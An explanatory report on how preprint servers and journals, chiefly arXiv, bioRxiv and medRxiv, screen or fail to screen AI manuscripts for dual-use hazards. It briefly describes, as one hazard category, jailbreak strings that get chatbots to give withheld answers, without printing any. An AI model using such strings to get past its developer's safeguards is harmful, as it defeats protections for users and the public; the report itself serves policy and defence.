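# Hazard screening of AI manuscripts by preprint servers and journals

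## How an AI paper becomes public and what could make it hazardous

Hazard screening checks whether making a manuscript public could help someone cause serious harm. Biologists have long done it, because an experiment that helps prevent an epidemic can also reveal how to start one. Papers on artificial intelligence (AI) now raise the same concern, and they usually reach readers faster than biology papers do, with fewer people checking them first.

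Preprint servers, journals and conferences could all screen manuscripts for hazards. Each is a venue, meaning any outlet outside the authors' own organization that decides whether to make a paper public. A preprint is a complete manuscript that its authors make public before peer review, or without it. A preprint server is a site that hosts preprints after light checks. The best known are arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and medRxiv (medicine).

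Withholding research has drawbacks, and the argument against it is old. During the Cold War, some US officials feared that open physics research would help the Soviet missile program. In 1982, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that openly demonstrated achievement gave more security than secrecy did. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University described this history at a workshop whose proceedings are the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) ("in silico" means done on a computer). She gave the H5N1 influenza virus, now spreading in birds and cows, as a current example, saying that scientists know less about it than they could, partly because research on it has been so hard to do.

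### From the laboratory to the public

When a team at an AI company writes a paper on how it trained a new model, colleagues read the manuscript before the company releases it, and managers, lawyers and safety staff may read it too. Outsiders have no say at this stage, called internal review. The company can delay the paper, cut parts of it or drop it, and people outside may never learn that it existed. At universities, internal review is often much less thorough, and sometimes consists only of a supervisor's approval.

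The team then uploads the paper to arXiv, whose moderators are the first outsiders with a chance to stop it. They check a submission for scope, form and scholarly interest before the server announces it. This check is much lighter than peer review, and the paper normally appears within days. A moderator can also place a hold, which keeps the submission from public view while someone looks further.

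The paper next goes to a conference or a journal. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences such as NeurIPS, while AI papers with a biological subject often go to journals such as *Science* and *Nature*. Referees spend weeks or months on a manuscript, and an editor or program chair can reject it or demand changes. But if the preprint is already on arXiv, a rejection withholds only the venue's endorsement, so editors have real power over what becomes public only when authors wait for review before posting.

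Finally, authors post code and model weights on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, often on the same day as the preprint. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's help. The sites can remove files after a complaint, but they can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Ordinary publishing rules encourage this last step. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory told the National Academies workshop that most journals require authors to release their models or code with their results. Feilim Mac Gabhann of the journal *PLOS Computational Biology* said that 98 percent of published studies share code, which seems high for science as a whole and may hold only for computational fields. Journals make case-by-case exceptions for biosecurity, but the default favors releasing the code or models, which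 are the easiest part of a hazardous paper to use.

These steps can happen in any order. A company can announce a model in a blog post, release the weights that afternoon, and post the paper a month later or never. Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-chaired the workshop, listed code repositories, data portals, paid online access to models, talks, blogs and social media among the ways computational research becomes public. Most of these channels have no one acting as an editor.

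### Four kinds of hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The word "true" matters for screening because a careful, reproducible paper may be more hazardous than a botched one with a frightening title. Peer reviewers reward the same care and reproducibility that make a dangerous result usable. AI manuscripts can carry such hazards in at least four ways.

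Some AI papers describe models that design biological or chemical agents. One example is a paper on a model that proposes new viral genomes, published with enough detail for others to run the model. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* described real, new viruses that researchers had made with AI. These were more than 90 percent similar to known viruses that infect bacteria, so they don't threaten people, but the method is still worrying. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues looked for an AI counterpart to each established category of risky biology. They judged that scientists had fully realized and validated only one of these AI capabilities, generating viral variants that evade immunity. Researchers had explored the design of more toxic molecules only computationally.

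Experts disagree about how dangerous such a paper is today. Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology, who co-chaired a National Academies study of AI in the life sciences, told the 2025 workshop that designs on a computer are hypotheses and become a concern only when someone builds them. In her view, the data needed to make a highly transmissible virus with these tools did not exist, and the benefits outweighed the risks. She was judging the situation at the time, and she also called for close monitoring. Her assessment applies less to toxins, which she thought were technically more feasible than viruses, though still hard.

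Other manuscripts present tools for cyberattacks. A paper might describe an AI agent that searches a program for security flaws and then writes working code to exploit them. Defenders want such a tool so they can find the flaws first. The text may be fairly harmless, since readers learn mainly that such an agent is possible. In that case, most of the hazard is in the accompanying code.

A third hazard is an attack on AI systems already in public use. For example, a paper might print a short string of text that, when added to almost any question, gets a commercial chatbot to give answers its developer trained it to withhold. The hazardous part of such a paper can be a single line. Delaying publication by a few weeks can prevent most of the harm with little loss to science, because the string stops working once the developer fixes the weakness. Delay does far less for a paper on designing pathogens,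 because nobody can fix people's vulnerability to a pathogen that quickly.

Methods that make powerful models cheaper to build can also be hazardous. Suppose a paper shows how to train a given model with a tenth of the computing. Nothing in it mentions weapons or crime, and nearly everyone who uses it will do something useful with it. But groups with less money, and perhaps no interest in safeguards, can now build what only a few careful companies could build before. Such a method can also undercut regulation. A 2023 executive order, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Under a rule of that type, a model that once took 5 × 10²³ operations would take 5 × 10²² and fall below the threshold with its abilities unchanged. However, a large part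 of machine-learning research aims at efficiency, so a screen that flagged all of it would be useless, and it is hard to say which papers it should flag.

### What the biological definitions cover

People drafting screening rules for AI papers are likely to start with US biosecurity policy, which has developed its definition of "dangerous research" over two decades. After the anthrax letters of 2001, a National Academies committee named seven activities that could lower the barriers to biological weapons, and its 2004 report led the government to set up a biosecurity advisory board. A formal policy defined dual-use research of concern (DURC) in 2012. The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a web page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes DURC as life-sciences research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, information, products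 or technologies that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

Read alone, that wording is broad, and "information" could include a trained model. But the 2012 policy and its 2014 companion applied only to seven categories of experiment with 15 agents and toxins.

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) widened both lists and replaced "directly" with a looser test, misapplication "with no, or only minor, modification". Research fell under its DURC rules if it involved a listed agent or toxin, if researchers could expect one of nine outcomes (such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment), and if the institution or funder judged that it met the DURC definition. The policy also defined a pathogen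 with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP). A pathogen has pandemic potential if it can probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease. It is a PEPP if it also results from experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, or help it evade existing immunity, so that it may significantly threaten public health, health systems or national security. The starting pathogen need not have had pandemic potential. Strains found in nature are not PEPPs, even if they are very deadly.

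That policy's effective date was 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, published by the White House as *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. They took more than fourteen months. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026 and is the current policy.

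The policy's central term, "dangerous gain-of-function research", covers work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. The policy bars federal agencies from funding such work. The new definitions omit DURC and PEPP, though editors and scientists still use both terms. Much of the system for applying the policy is unfinished. The National Institutes of Health's notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps flagged projects on pause until the agency sets its own requirements. Agencies have 90 days from the policy's date, until 18 October 2026, to establish an independent review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance.

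The 2026 policy gives less guidance on AI manuscripts than the 2024 policy did. In 2024 the government encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computational models that could directly enable the design of a PEPP or a novel agent, and to consider how to share the results responsibly. The 2026 policy has no such recommendation. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design novel agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy does apply once a funding proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that software designed. A White House-led group will monitor the overlap of biology and AI.

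The policy applies to work on a virus-designing model if a federally funded team also plans to build the viruses and they could turn out more dangerous. If the team does only computational work, the policy almost certainly does not apply. It also does not cover a model that designs synthetic nerve agents, because its definition covers microorganisms, infectious material and biologically derived toxins. Papers on hacking agents, chatbot attacks and low-cost training involve no biological agent. The policy binds researchers and institutions that take federal life-sciences money, which leaves out many AI companies. It places no duty on preprint servers or journals, stating only that outlets "should consider" review procedures for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work.

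Pannu and colleagues propose that evaluators of AI models organize their assessments around what a model can do instead of around lists of pathogens. They grant that lists set clear boundaries, but say that lists cannot keep up with the technology and give a false sense of security. The government moved in a similar direction in 2026 when it described its new approach as risk-based. This seems right for evaluating models, but the choice is harder for preprint servers and journals. A volunteer moderator with no training in virology can check a manuscript against a list in a minute, but cannot easily judge whether a design tool is dangerous.

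### When a venue can catch a paper

A venue stops a hazardous paper only if three conditions hold together:

1. The paper reaches the venue before it is public.
2. The venue's rule covers the hazard, and someone there recognizes it.
3. The venue can act so that the paper does not simply appear elsewhere.

Because all three conditions must hold, middling performance on each gives a poor result overall. In an invented example, a venue receives 60 of every 100 hazardous papers before they are public, its staff recognize half of those 60, and half of the authors they stop then drop the paper or cut the dangerous part. The venue has kept 15 of the 100 from becoming public in hazardous form. To stop most such papers, a venue would have to do very well on all three counts.

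A preprint server such as arXiv has a better chance than any journal or conference of catching a hazardous paper before it is public, because papers usually go there first. Journals are better able to recognize a hazard because they have specialist editors and can call on more experts, but even their judgment is unreliable. Valda Vinson of *Science* told the National Academies workshop that editors consult several experts in borderline cases and that journals lack a good general solution. Gronvall thought it nearly impossible to predict how a design will perform in the laboratory or how a malicious reader might use it. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, nobody had published an independent biosecurity assessment of an AI model trained on biological sequences or structures, so screeners had none to consult.

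Del Valle suggested three questions that a non-specialist could at least start with: whether the work enables a harmful capability, whether someone without special knowledge could exploit or enhance it, and whether it could inform or inspire a malicious actor. She had biological models in mind, but the questions apply equally well to a hacking agent. They work poorly for a cheaper training method, because the answer to each would be "perhaps, eventually".

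Venues have the least control over the last condition. Authors whom one server turns away can use another, or their own website. Even if a paper is kept from the public entirely, that may not last, because other people can repeat the work. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that some developers of biological models had left virology data out of training, while the data stayed on the web for others to use. Stuart made the same objection to releasing a model but withholding its data, saying that a determined group could retrain it on a different data set, while legitimate users would have a worse tool. Open weights make the problem worse. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, released it with its code, and Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* notes that control gets harder once such a tool has spread. A journal that receives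 the paper afterwards can still edit the text, but it cannot recall the model.

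## What arXiv's moderators check

The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1991, and it received about 10 submissions a month at first. It now hosts more than 3 million articles and has nearly 30 staff, and on 1 July 2026 it left Cornell University to become an independent nonprofit. Volunteers still do most of the moderating, and they usually get one chance to look at each paper.

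### From upload to announcement

Authors need an account, and anyone submitting to a subject area for the first time also needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in that field. Until January 2026, an academic email address was enough on its own (Gault 2026). Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the aim of the change was "mostly to try and discourage very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish (Jones 2026).

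Endorsers judge the author more than the paper. arXiv asks them either to know the author or to see the manuscript, and to check that the paper suits the subject area, but doesn't expect them to read it in detail. Most people who could write a seriously hazardous AI paper know their field well, and many have posted in it before and so need no new endorsement. The endorsement requirement probably keeps out few people other than cranks and spammers.

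According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv also runs an algorithm that looks for unchecked chatbot output, and a quality-assurance tool can flag a paper for further human review. In the magazine's account, neither is used to find hazards.

A volunteer moderator then decides whether the paper meets arXiv's standards and whether the author chose the right category. Moderators hold the highest degree in their field, and both arXiv's staff and a committee for the discipline must approve them. Moderators don't send authors comments.

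Moderators can do this check quickly because they know the discipline, but that knowledge helps much less with a hazard from another field, and arXiv's published process has no step for consulting an outside expert such as a virologist. Moderators must also keep submissions confidential, as journal referees do, so a worried moderator can't simply email the manuscript to a friend who works in biosecurity.

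arXiv has already accepted a similar argument about language. Since February 2026 it has required an English version of every paper, and Physics Today reports that one of the two deciding reasons was that moderators can't judge submissions in languages they can't read.

If a moderator thinks a paper is in the wrong category, arXiv can move it. It can also add or remove cross-lists, which are secondary categories where the paper is also announced. A paper on a genome-designing model could reasonably go under machine learning or quantitative biology, and the choice probably affects which moderators see it, though the paper is public either way.

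The power to hold submissions is arXiv's most useful one for hazard screening, and its staff already use it routinely for other reasons. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that holds have risen faster than rejections, and many held papers are eventually rejected.

If a paper isn't put on hold, arXiv's moderators have between 6 and 78 hours to notice a problem before it becomes public. According to the help page *Availability of submissions*, arXiv has a submission cut-off at 14:00 US Eastern time and announces new papers at 20:00 from Sunday to Thursday. A paper submitted just before the cut-off on a Tuesday can be public six hours later. One submitted just after the cut-off on a Thursday waits 78 hours, until Sunday evening, and one submitted just after Friday's cut-off waits equally long, until Monday evening. These longest waits fall over a weekend, when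 volunteer moderators may not be working.

Only authors can appeal when arXiv declines their paper. An author sends the manuscript and a case for it to arXiv's staff, who pass both to appellate moderators (see the help page *Appealing a moderation decision*). The moderators settle most appeals within two weeks. If they refuse, the author cannot appeal again, but the section chair will look into procedural complaints.

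arXiv gives no detailed reasons for a refusal, before or after an appeal. That must frustrate authors in ordinary cases. With a hazardous paper it would have one advantage, since a full explanation could point to the most dangerous part. But an author who doesn't know what the objection was can't fix it. Appellate moderators do sometimes ask for changes before they accept a paper, and this is the closest arXiv's process comes to redaction, meaning publication with chosen details removed.

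### The volume of submissions

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, a record. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's own announcement of its latest limits, compares that with 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about one ticket for every four or five papers. September had at most 22 evenings on which arXiv announces papers, so moderators had to deal with more than 1,800 submissions for each of them.

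arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 new articles in computer science, where most AI papers go, and another 15,395 cross-listed from other fields. Physics Today reports an average of roughly 24,000 submissions a month across arXiv, which would make computer science just under half of the total.

The share is probably higher now, though it is unclear by how much. The Insider (2026), a Russian-language outlet, reports that submissions to cs.AI, arXiv's artificial-intelligence category, have grown sixfold in two years. Gault gives that figure for all of computer science, which is almost certainly a slip. Even if every paper in September 2026 had been in computer science, sixfold growth would put the field at about 6,700 submissions in September 2024, yet it had 8,432 in January 2025, its slowest month of that year. The figure is much easier to believe for cs.AI, so the category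 that a screen for hazardous AI papers would most need to cover is growing about three times as fast as arXiv as a whole.

### The grounds for refusal

arXiv publishes a list of reasons for which it may decline a paper. As the list stood in October 2026, it came to roughly this:

| Ground | What arXiv may decline |
|---|---|
| Form | Careless or incomplete papers, unprofessional language, the wrong file format |
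| Scholarly interest | Work with little originality or significance, course projects, research proposals, news, political statements |
| Honesty | Plagiarism, falsified content, misrepresented data or affiliations |
| AI tools | Papers whose authors don't report significant use of them, or list one as an author |
| Subject | Fields that arXiv doesn't cover |
| Duplication and rate | Several similar papers from one author, or more papers than the limit allows |
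| Rights | Work that the submitter has no legal authority to license, or that includes referees' comments word for word |
| Images | Pictures likely to cause egregious offense |

None of these grounds concerns what a reader could do with the work. Suppose experienced researchers submit a paper on an AI agent that finds and exploits software flaws better than earlier agents did. If the paper is carefully written and they own the rights, it meets every requirement. The agent's improvement over earlier ones even strengthens the paper's case for scholarly interest, because it makes the result more significant.

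Of arXiv's rules, the one on images comes closest to a rule about harm. arXiv warns authors that obscene, sexualized or violent pictures may offend, and that some images have troubling histories, such as "Lena", a crop from a magazine of female nudes that researchers long used to test image-processing software. The rule addresses the distress of people who see the images, not the risk that a reader will use the paper to injure others. Still, it shows that arXiv will sometimes turn away sound research because of its effect on others. The rule is also flexible, since arXiv accepts that the right circumstances can justify almost any image. A rule on hazardous content would need similar flexibility, because defenders often need the details that attackers want.

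The published list is explicitly incomplete, and arXiv decides at its sole discretion. It also "reserves the right to decline or remove any content", which is broad enough to cover any hazardous paper. arXiv is a private organization, and if its staff believed a manuscript would help someone build a weapon, they could decline it under the existing rules without having to prove the danger to anyone.

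The clause is a weak safeguard, though. It allows arXiv to refuse a hazardous paper but does not assign anyone to look for one, whereas bioRxiv's staff check submissions for biosecurity risks. arXiv has published no definition of a hazard and no contact for doubtful cases, so two moderators could reasonably reach opposite decisions on the same paper. A moderator with a vague worry, no training in the subject and a long queue will probably let the paper through, since the published rules give no reason to stop it.

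There is no publicly known case of arXiv using the clause against a paper because it was hazardous, and its staff don't seem to have publicly discussed dual-use screening. This is only weak evidence about what arXiv has done, because moderators keep what they read confidential and arXiv doesn't explain its refusals in detail. If it ever did refuse a dangerous paper, probably only the authors would know, and they might not know why.

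### What arXiv can undo

An author can delete a submission before arXiv announces it, leaving no trace that readers could find. After announcement, the paper is part of the permanent scholarly record. The author can still withdraw it, but according to the help page *Withdrawing an article*, this only adds a new version. That version becomes the default page, which shows who withdrew the paper and why, and offers no download. The submission history still links to the earlier versions, and anyone can download their full text.

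arXiv's process for withdrawing or replacing papers works badly for hazards. Suppose an AI laboratory posts a paper on Monday and notices on Wednesday that an appendix has enough detail for a stranger to repeat an attack. If the laboratory withdraws the paper, arXiv will publish its reason on the same page as a link to the version with the appendix, so readers could learn from an honest reason where to find the hazardous material. Posting a redacted version 2 would also leave version 1 online.

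arXiv considers requests to remove an announced paper only if the submitter had no legal right to agree to the license. Its staff can withdraw a paper that breaks arXiv's policies, but if they do it in the usual way, the text remains readable. Full deletion does happen. arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page counted 156 deleted articles in March 2026, against nearly 3 million submissions, which is about one in 19,000. arXiv doesn't give the reasons there, and some may well have been legal. The number does show that deletion is technically possible and that arXiv almost never does it.

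Deletion would also come late, because arXiv emails new papers to its subscribers on the night of the announcement or the next morning. arXiv also has agreements with two outside digital preservation services, according to the *latest news* page of its blog. These services keep independent copies to protect the scientific record, which would presumably make a dangerous paper harder to remove. A hazard check on arXiv would therefore have to happen before announcement to be of much use.

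### The new rules of 2025 and 2026

arXiv has tightened its rules repeatedly since the autumn of 2025, starting with computer science. Review articles, which survey other people's research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, now need proof that they have already passed peer review at a journal or conference. Without it, arXiv will probably reject them. 404 Media quoted arXiv as saying that it received hundreds of review articles every month and that language models had made them easy to produce. arXiv presented this as stricter enforcement of an old rule more than as a new one. The Decoder, covering the same change, described volunteers struggling with the surge of papers.

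The endorsement rule followed in January 2026, and in May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. Authors may still use language models. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence". Examples include a chatbot's leftover offer to make further changes (TechSpot, 2026) and citations of papers that don't exist (CERN Courier). A moderator has to flag and document the evidence, and a section chair must confirm the ban (The Next Web). The author can appeal. After the year is up, arXiv may ask for peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before lifting the restriction.

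On 1 October 2026 arXiv introduced its broadest submission limit, which applies to every author in every field. Each person may submit at most two new papers per calendar month and have at most three active submissions at a time. Previously, moderators limited individual authors when they saw fit. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools and improves its own moderation tools and procedures. According to The Insider, rejected papers count toward the monthly limit, and a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it.

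All of these rules deal with quality or quantity. The hacking-agent researchers from the earlier example wrote their own paper and submit twice a year, so they comply with every rule. The cap wouldn't slow even a prolific laboratory much, because ten colleagues taking turns uploading could post 20 papers in a month.

The rule on review articles may occasionally keep hazardous material off arXiv, though that is not its purpose. A survey that collects scattered methods of attacking AI systems in one place can be more useful to an attacker than any of the papers it cites, and arXiv now accepts such a survey only after a journal or conference has accepted it. Even then, the referees may have assessed only its scholarship.

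### Room for another check

Most of these changes save moderators time by moving work to others. Endorsers vouch for newcomers, journals and conferences vet review articles, and the cap pushes authors to choose which papers are worth submitting. Anyone can do the checks left to arXiv, such as counting submissions, confirming a letter of acceptance or spotting a sentence in which a chatbot offers its help. Hazards are rarely as obvious, and someone who understands the subject has to read the paper to find them.

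Moderators are already short of time. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, he said, good papers can wait "for days or weeks". One extra minute per paper, enough to read an abstract but not to judge a genome-designing model, would have added about 670 hours of work in September.

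In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, research-integrity experts supported the one-year ban but questioned whether arXiv could police it at scale. One pointed out that arXiv's stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, and that checking quality was never its main job. The objection applies more strongly to hazard screening, since many authors and readers chose arXiv because it doesn't act as a gatekeeper.

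Stricter rules also burden authors. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, argues that it makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have, not on how much good science people are doing. A hazard check would take up some of that same time. If hazard refusals counted toward the cap as other rejections do, an author whose harmless paper moderators refused by mistake would also lose half of that month's allowance. A long hold would occupy one of the author's three active places.

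Still, arXiv is better able to add a hazard check than its reliance on overworked volunteers suggests. In about a year it has introduced several unpopular rules and kept to them. According to Physics Today, administrators described record pushback against the English-language rule, which took effect anyway. arXiv already has software that flags papers and staff who put them on hold, and its ban procedure includes a second opinion and an appeal. That covers most of what a hazard screen needs, but arXiv lacks a definition of what to look for and people with the expertise and time to apply it.

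Better software could save some of that time, but arXiv would have to build and maintain it. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the difficulty was testing tools and putting them into service, "not the lack of possible tools and counters." He added that such tools soon stop being useful because AI systems change and users adapt to arXiv's measures. A filter for hazardous topics might last longer, since most people who write hazardous papers are proud of their results and aren't trying to hide them. But to test one, arXiv would need papers that experts had already sorted into hazardous and harmless, and its moderators aren't trained to do that sorting.

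## How bioRxiv and medRxiv screen for dual-use content

bioRxiv and medRxiv ask of every submission a question that arXiv's published rules leave out: could posting this paper harm the public? People with training in biology or medicine answer it, usually within a few days.

Richard Sever co-founded bioRxiv in 2013 and medRxiv in 2019. The research institute Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory housed both servers until the independent nonprofit openRxiv took over. Sever is openRxiv's chief science and strategy officer, according to *Richard Sever*, a short Time profile (Hu, 2025).

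### From submission to posting

bioRxiv (2022) set out its procedure step by step. Staff with scientific and editorial experience look at a submission first. They check that the author has filled in the forms correctly and that the manuscript is a research article about biology with new data. They also look for photographs or other details that would identify a patient. Software compares the text with material already online, to detect plagiarism and papers that have appeared elsewhere.

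The manuscript then goes to an Affiliate, a volunteer scientist who leads a research group. Affiliates mainly consider whether the manuscript presents biological research and whether posting it as a preprint could harm the public. An Affiliate who has doubts on either point flags the paper for the staff to discuss.

bioRxiv's screeners can escalate a submission at any stage to the content team, which discusses it and can bring in the founders, other Affiliates or outside advisers. bioRxiv may then return the manuscript for the authors to address the concern, or decline it as "better disseminated after peer review". medRxiv (2022) described almost the same sequence, except that its Affiliates are volunteer clinicians and other health professionals.

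An Affiliate who is worried about a paper can raise the concern with someone, an option that arXiv's published process doesn't give its moderators. The timetable also helps, because medRxiv posts preprints in the order it approves them, so a paper waits until someone gets to it. arXiv announces papers on a fixed schedule unless someone holds them, so a hazard that everyone overlooks becomes public by default. Neither bioRxiv nor medRxiv lets authors choose a posting date.

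Both servers reject laboratory protocols and software tool announcements that are not part of a complete research article. This rule about article type gives little protection against misuse, because the same protocol is acceptable inside a full paper. A paper on a biological AI model must include results, such as examples of the model's output, which at least give an Affiliate something concrete to judge.

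The most hazardous part of an AI paper may be in its supplementary files, where authors often put code or lists of designed sequences. medRxiv posts these files as the authors supply them and requires only that its screeners can open them easily. Neither server's description of its screening makes clear whether Affiliates read them, so a screener could find the main text harmless and never open a file that someone could misuse.

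### What counts as harm

medRxiv explicitly includes dual-use research among the things it screens for. In the 2024 version of its answers to common questions, medRxiv lists material that could endanger patients or the public, and includes "studies describing dual-use research of concern". Next to these it puts work that could undermine accepted advice on infectious disease, immunization or treatment. That text dates from before openRxiv took over. It also stops short of a ban, since the list covers what screeners look for and doesn't commit medRxiv to refusing everything they find.

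bioRxiv's 2022 description doesn't use the term "dual use". Its example of a harmful submission is a paper disputing the connection between tobacco and cancer. Sever has said that both servers screen for dangerous material, so in practice bioRxiv's Affiliates probably treat a paper on a more transmissible virus as a possible public harm. But they have to infer this from a question that bioRxiv illustrates with a different kind of danger.

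A paper that wrongly clears tobacco of causing cancer hurts people who believe it. Peer review is a sensible answer to that problem, because referees can find the mistake and an editor can reject the paper or require a correction. It does much less about a paper that correctly explains how to make a virus spread more easily, which hurts people if somebody uses it. Referees who confirm that the method works and ask for a fuller description make the paper more useful to an attacker. Sending such a paper to a journal only helps if the journal has its own dual-use review, or if the delay is valuable in itself.

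The servers' examples suggest that they designed the harm question mostly with false or premature claims in mind. In 2022, medRxiv's example of a harmful paper was one that might make people less willing to follow critical public health measures. This focus is understandable for medRxiv, which opened a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Hu, it was receiving hundreds of papers a week by March 2020, and Sever's team worked 14-hour days, seven days a week, to screen them.

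medRxiv also does not define "dual-use research of concern" when it mentions the term. An Affiliate looking for a definition in current US policy would find that the term has been replaced, and the new definition would exclude nearly every AI model.

### Why medRxiv checks more

medRxiv's staff check three further things. If a study involved people, their samples or their data, the authors normally have to show that an independent ethics body approved or exempted it. A clinical trial must have a number from a recognized public registry. And the paper must not let anyone work out who the patients were.

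The reason is that medRxiv's papers concern real patients and can quickly affect how doctors treat others. Sever told Hu about a trial that found the drug dexamethasone effective against severe COVID-19. It appeared on medRxiv many weeks before a journal published it, and doctors could act on it the same day. A flawed trial could have spread just as fast. The example also shows that mistakenly refusing a paper might delay an effective treatment.

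Staff can apply most of these checks without judging the science. For example, they only need to see whether a registration number is there. The privacy rule is more relevant to hazard screening. medRxiv asks authors to remove anything that identifies a patient directly, such as a name, an exact age or a photograph, and to leave fewer than three indirect clues, such as ethnicity or occupation. It suggests that authors invite readers to contact them for access to the removed details. If a paper can't do without identifying details that could do harm, medRxiv won't post it and recommends peer review at a journal.

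This is redaction with a simple form of tiered access, which publishes the findings but gives sensitive material only to people who ask and qualify. medRxiv already uses it routinely. The same arrangement could work for a paper whose danger is in one table or one file of sequences, but the servers have no rule for hazards as clear as "fewer than three indirect identifiers". It would also be a mistake to let authors decide who qualifies, since most have no way to vet a stranger who emails them.

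Like arXiv, medRxiv requires English. Its stated reason is that its staff can screen for "inappropriate or dangerous content" only in that language.

medRxiv can do little more than arXiv about a paper it has already posted, since withdrawn and superseded versions stay available through the page's history. medRxiv says it has removed papers for legal or safety reasons in extremely rare cases, so its staff have an established way to take down a dangerous paper. As with arXiv, other people may already have copies by then, because medRxiv offers free bulk access for machine analysis.

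### The figures, and the missing one

bioRxiv gave its usual screening time in 2022 as 24 to 48 hours, and medRxiv gave 2 to 4 days. Weekends, holidays and internal discussion can add to both. There is some independent support for the bioRxiv figure. In quantixed's *Screenager* (2020), an Affiliate analyzed the server's screening times and found that screening took about 24 hours, even though the server had grown massively and the queue had become longer.

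About 5 percent of bioRxiv submissions didn't meet its criteria in 2022. medRxiv's description gives no equivalent figure. *AI content is tainting preprints* (Price, 2025) cites a Nature report that the two servers together received roughly 7,000 submissions a month, or about 230 a day. In that report, Sever said the servers turned away more than ten manuscripts a day that seemed formulaic and might be AI-generated.

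Ten formulaic papers a day is about 300 a month, or a little over 4 percent of all submissions. By 2025, then, these papers alone made up nearly as large a share of the two servers' submissions as bioRxiv had refused for all reasons three years earlier. Either the total share refused has risen well above 5 percent, or these papers now make up most of the refusals. openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), dated 20 October, reports more AI-assisted submissions but not yet the "deluge" that other archives face. openRxiv has set up a working group on in silico research and consulted it, its boards and the wider research community about its approach to AI.

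None of these figures shows how many papers the servers have refused as dual-use hazards. Neither server's description of its screening breaks refusals down by reason, and outsiders can't infer the number from the overall refusal rate. Suppose that ten of the 7,000 papers submitted in a month were truly hazardous, and that the servers refused 340 others. The overall rate would be 5.0 percent if the Affiliates caught all ten hazardous papers and 4.9 percent if they missed all ten, too small a difference for outsiders to tell which had happened.

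A published count of papers refused on dual-use grounds would show whether Affiliates ever act on those grounds, and roughly how much work a similar screen would create elsewhere. If outside experts could also read the refused papers in confidence, they could estimate the screen's precision, the share of flagged papers that were truly hazardous. They still wouldn't know its sensitivity, the share of hazardous papers that it flags, because that depends on the ones it missed. Researchers have begun to look for dual-use content in the titles and abstracts that bioRxiv posted, but this can't show what the server turned away.

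Publishing a count of papers rejected over biosafety or biosecurity needn't be dangerous, since the count contains no details of any paper. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan said publicly in 2025 that the American Society for Microbiology, which publishes journals, had never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity, though it had asked authors for changes.

### Sever on what the servers need

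bioRxiv and medRxiv screen for potentially dangerous material, with a review that escalates as the risk increases, Sever said on a panel at the National Academies workshop on computational biology, held on 3 and 4 April 2025. He said preprint servers evaluate papers much more loosely than journals, which he thought can and should act as gatekeepers for information that ought not to spread widely. He wanted more resources for the servers' screening, saying, "We need a process for knowing what is something we should worry about."

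The servers had screeners, an escalation route and access to outside advisers, but one of their founders still thought they lacked a reliable way to decide which papers to escalate. An Affiliate who doesn't recognize a problem at the second step won't escalate the paper, however good the later steps are.

Outside advisers may not settle the matter either. During an earlier session, Sever asked why experts disagree about risk. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, had just been through a long review of a paper on how AI-designed proteins could evade DNA screening. He said experts' comments are essentially opinions that depend on how much risk each person tolerates. He had also found that the most cautious reviewers tended to have outsized influence, because the authors removed information until everyone was satisfied.

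Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins, had a better experience. His reviewers agreed fairly easily, perhaps because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than imagined ones. These two anecdotes are weak evidence and concern different products, but they suggest that bioRxiv would get more consistent advice by asking its advisers a narrow question than by asking whether a paper could cause "public harm" (National Academies).

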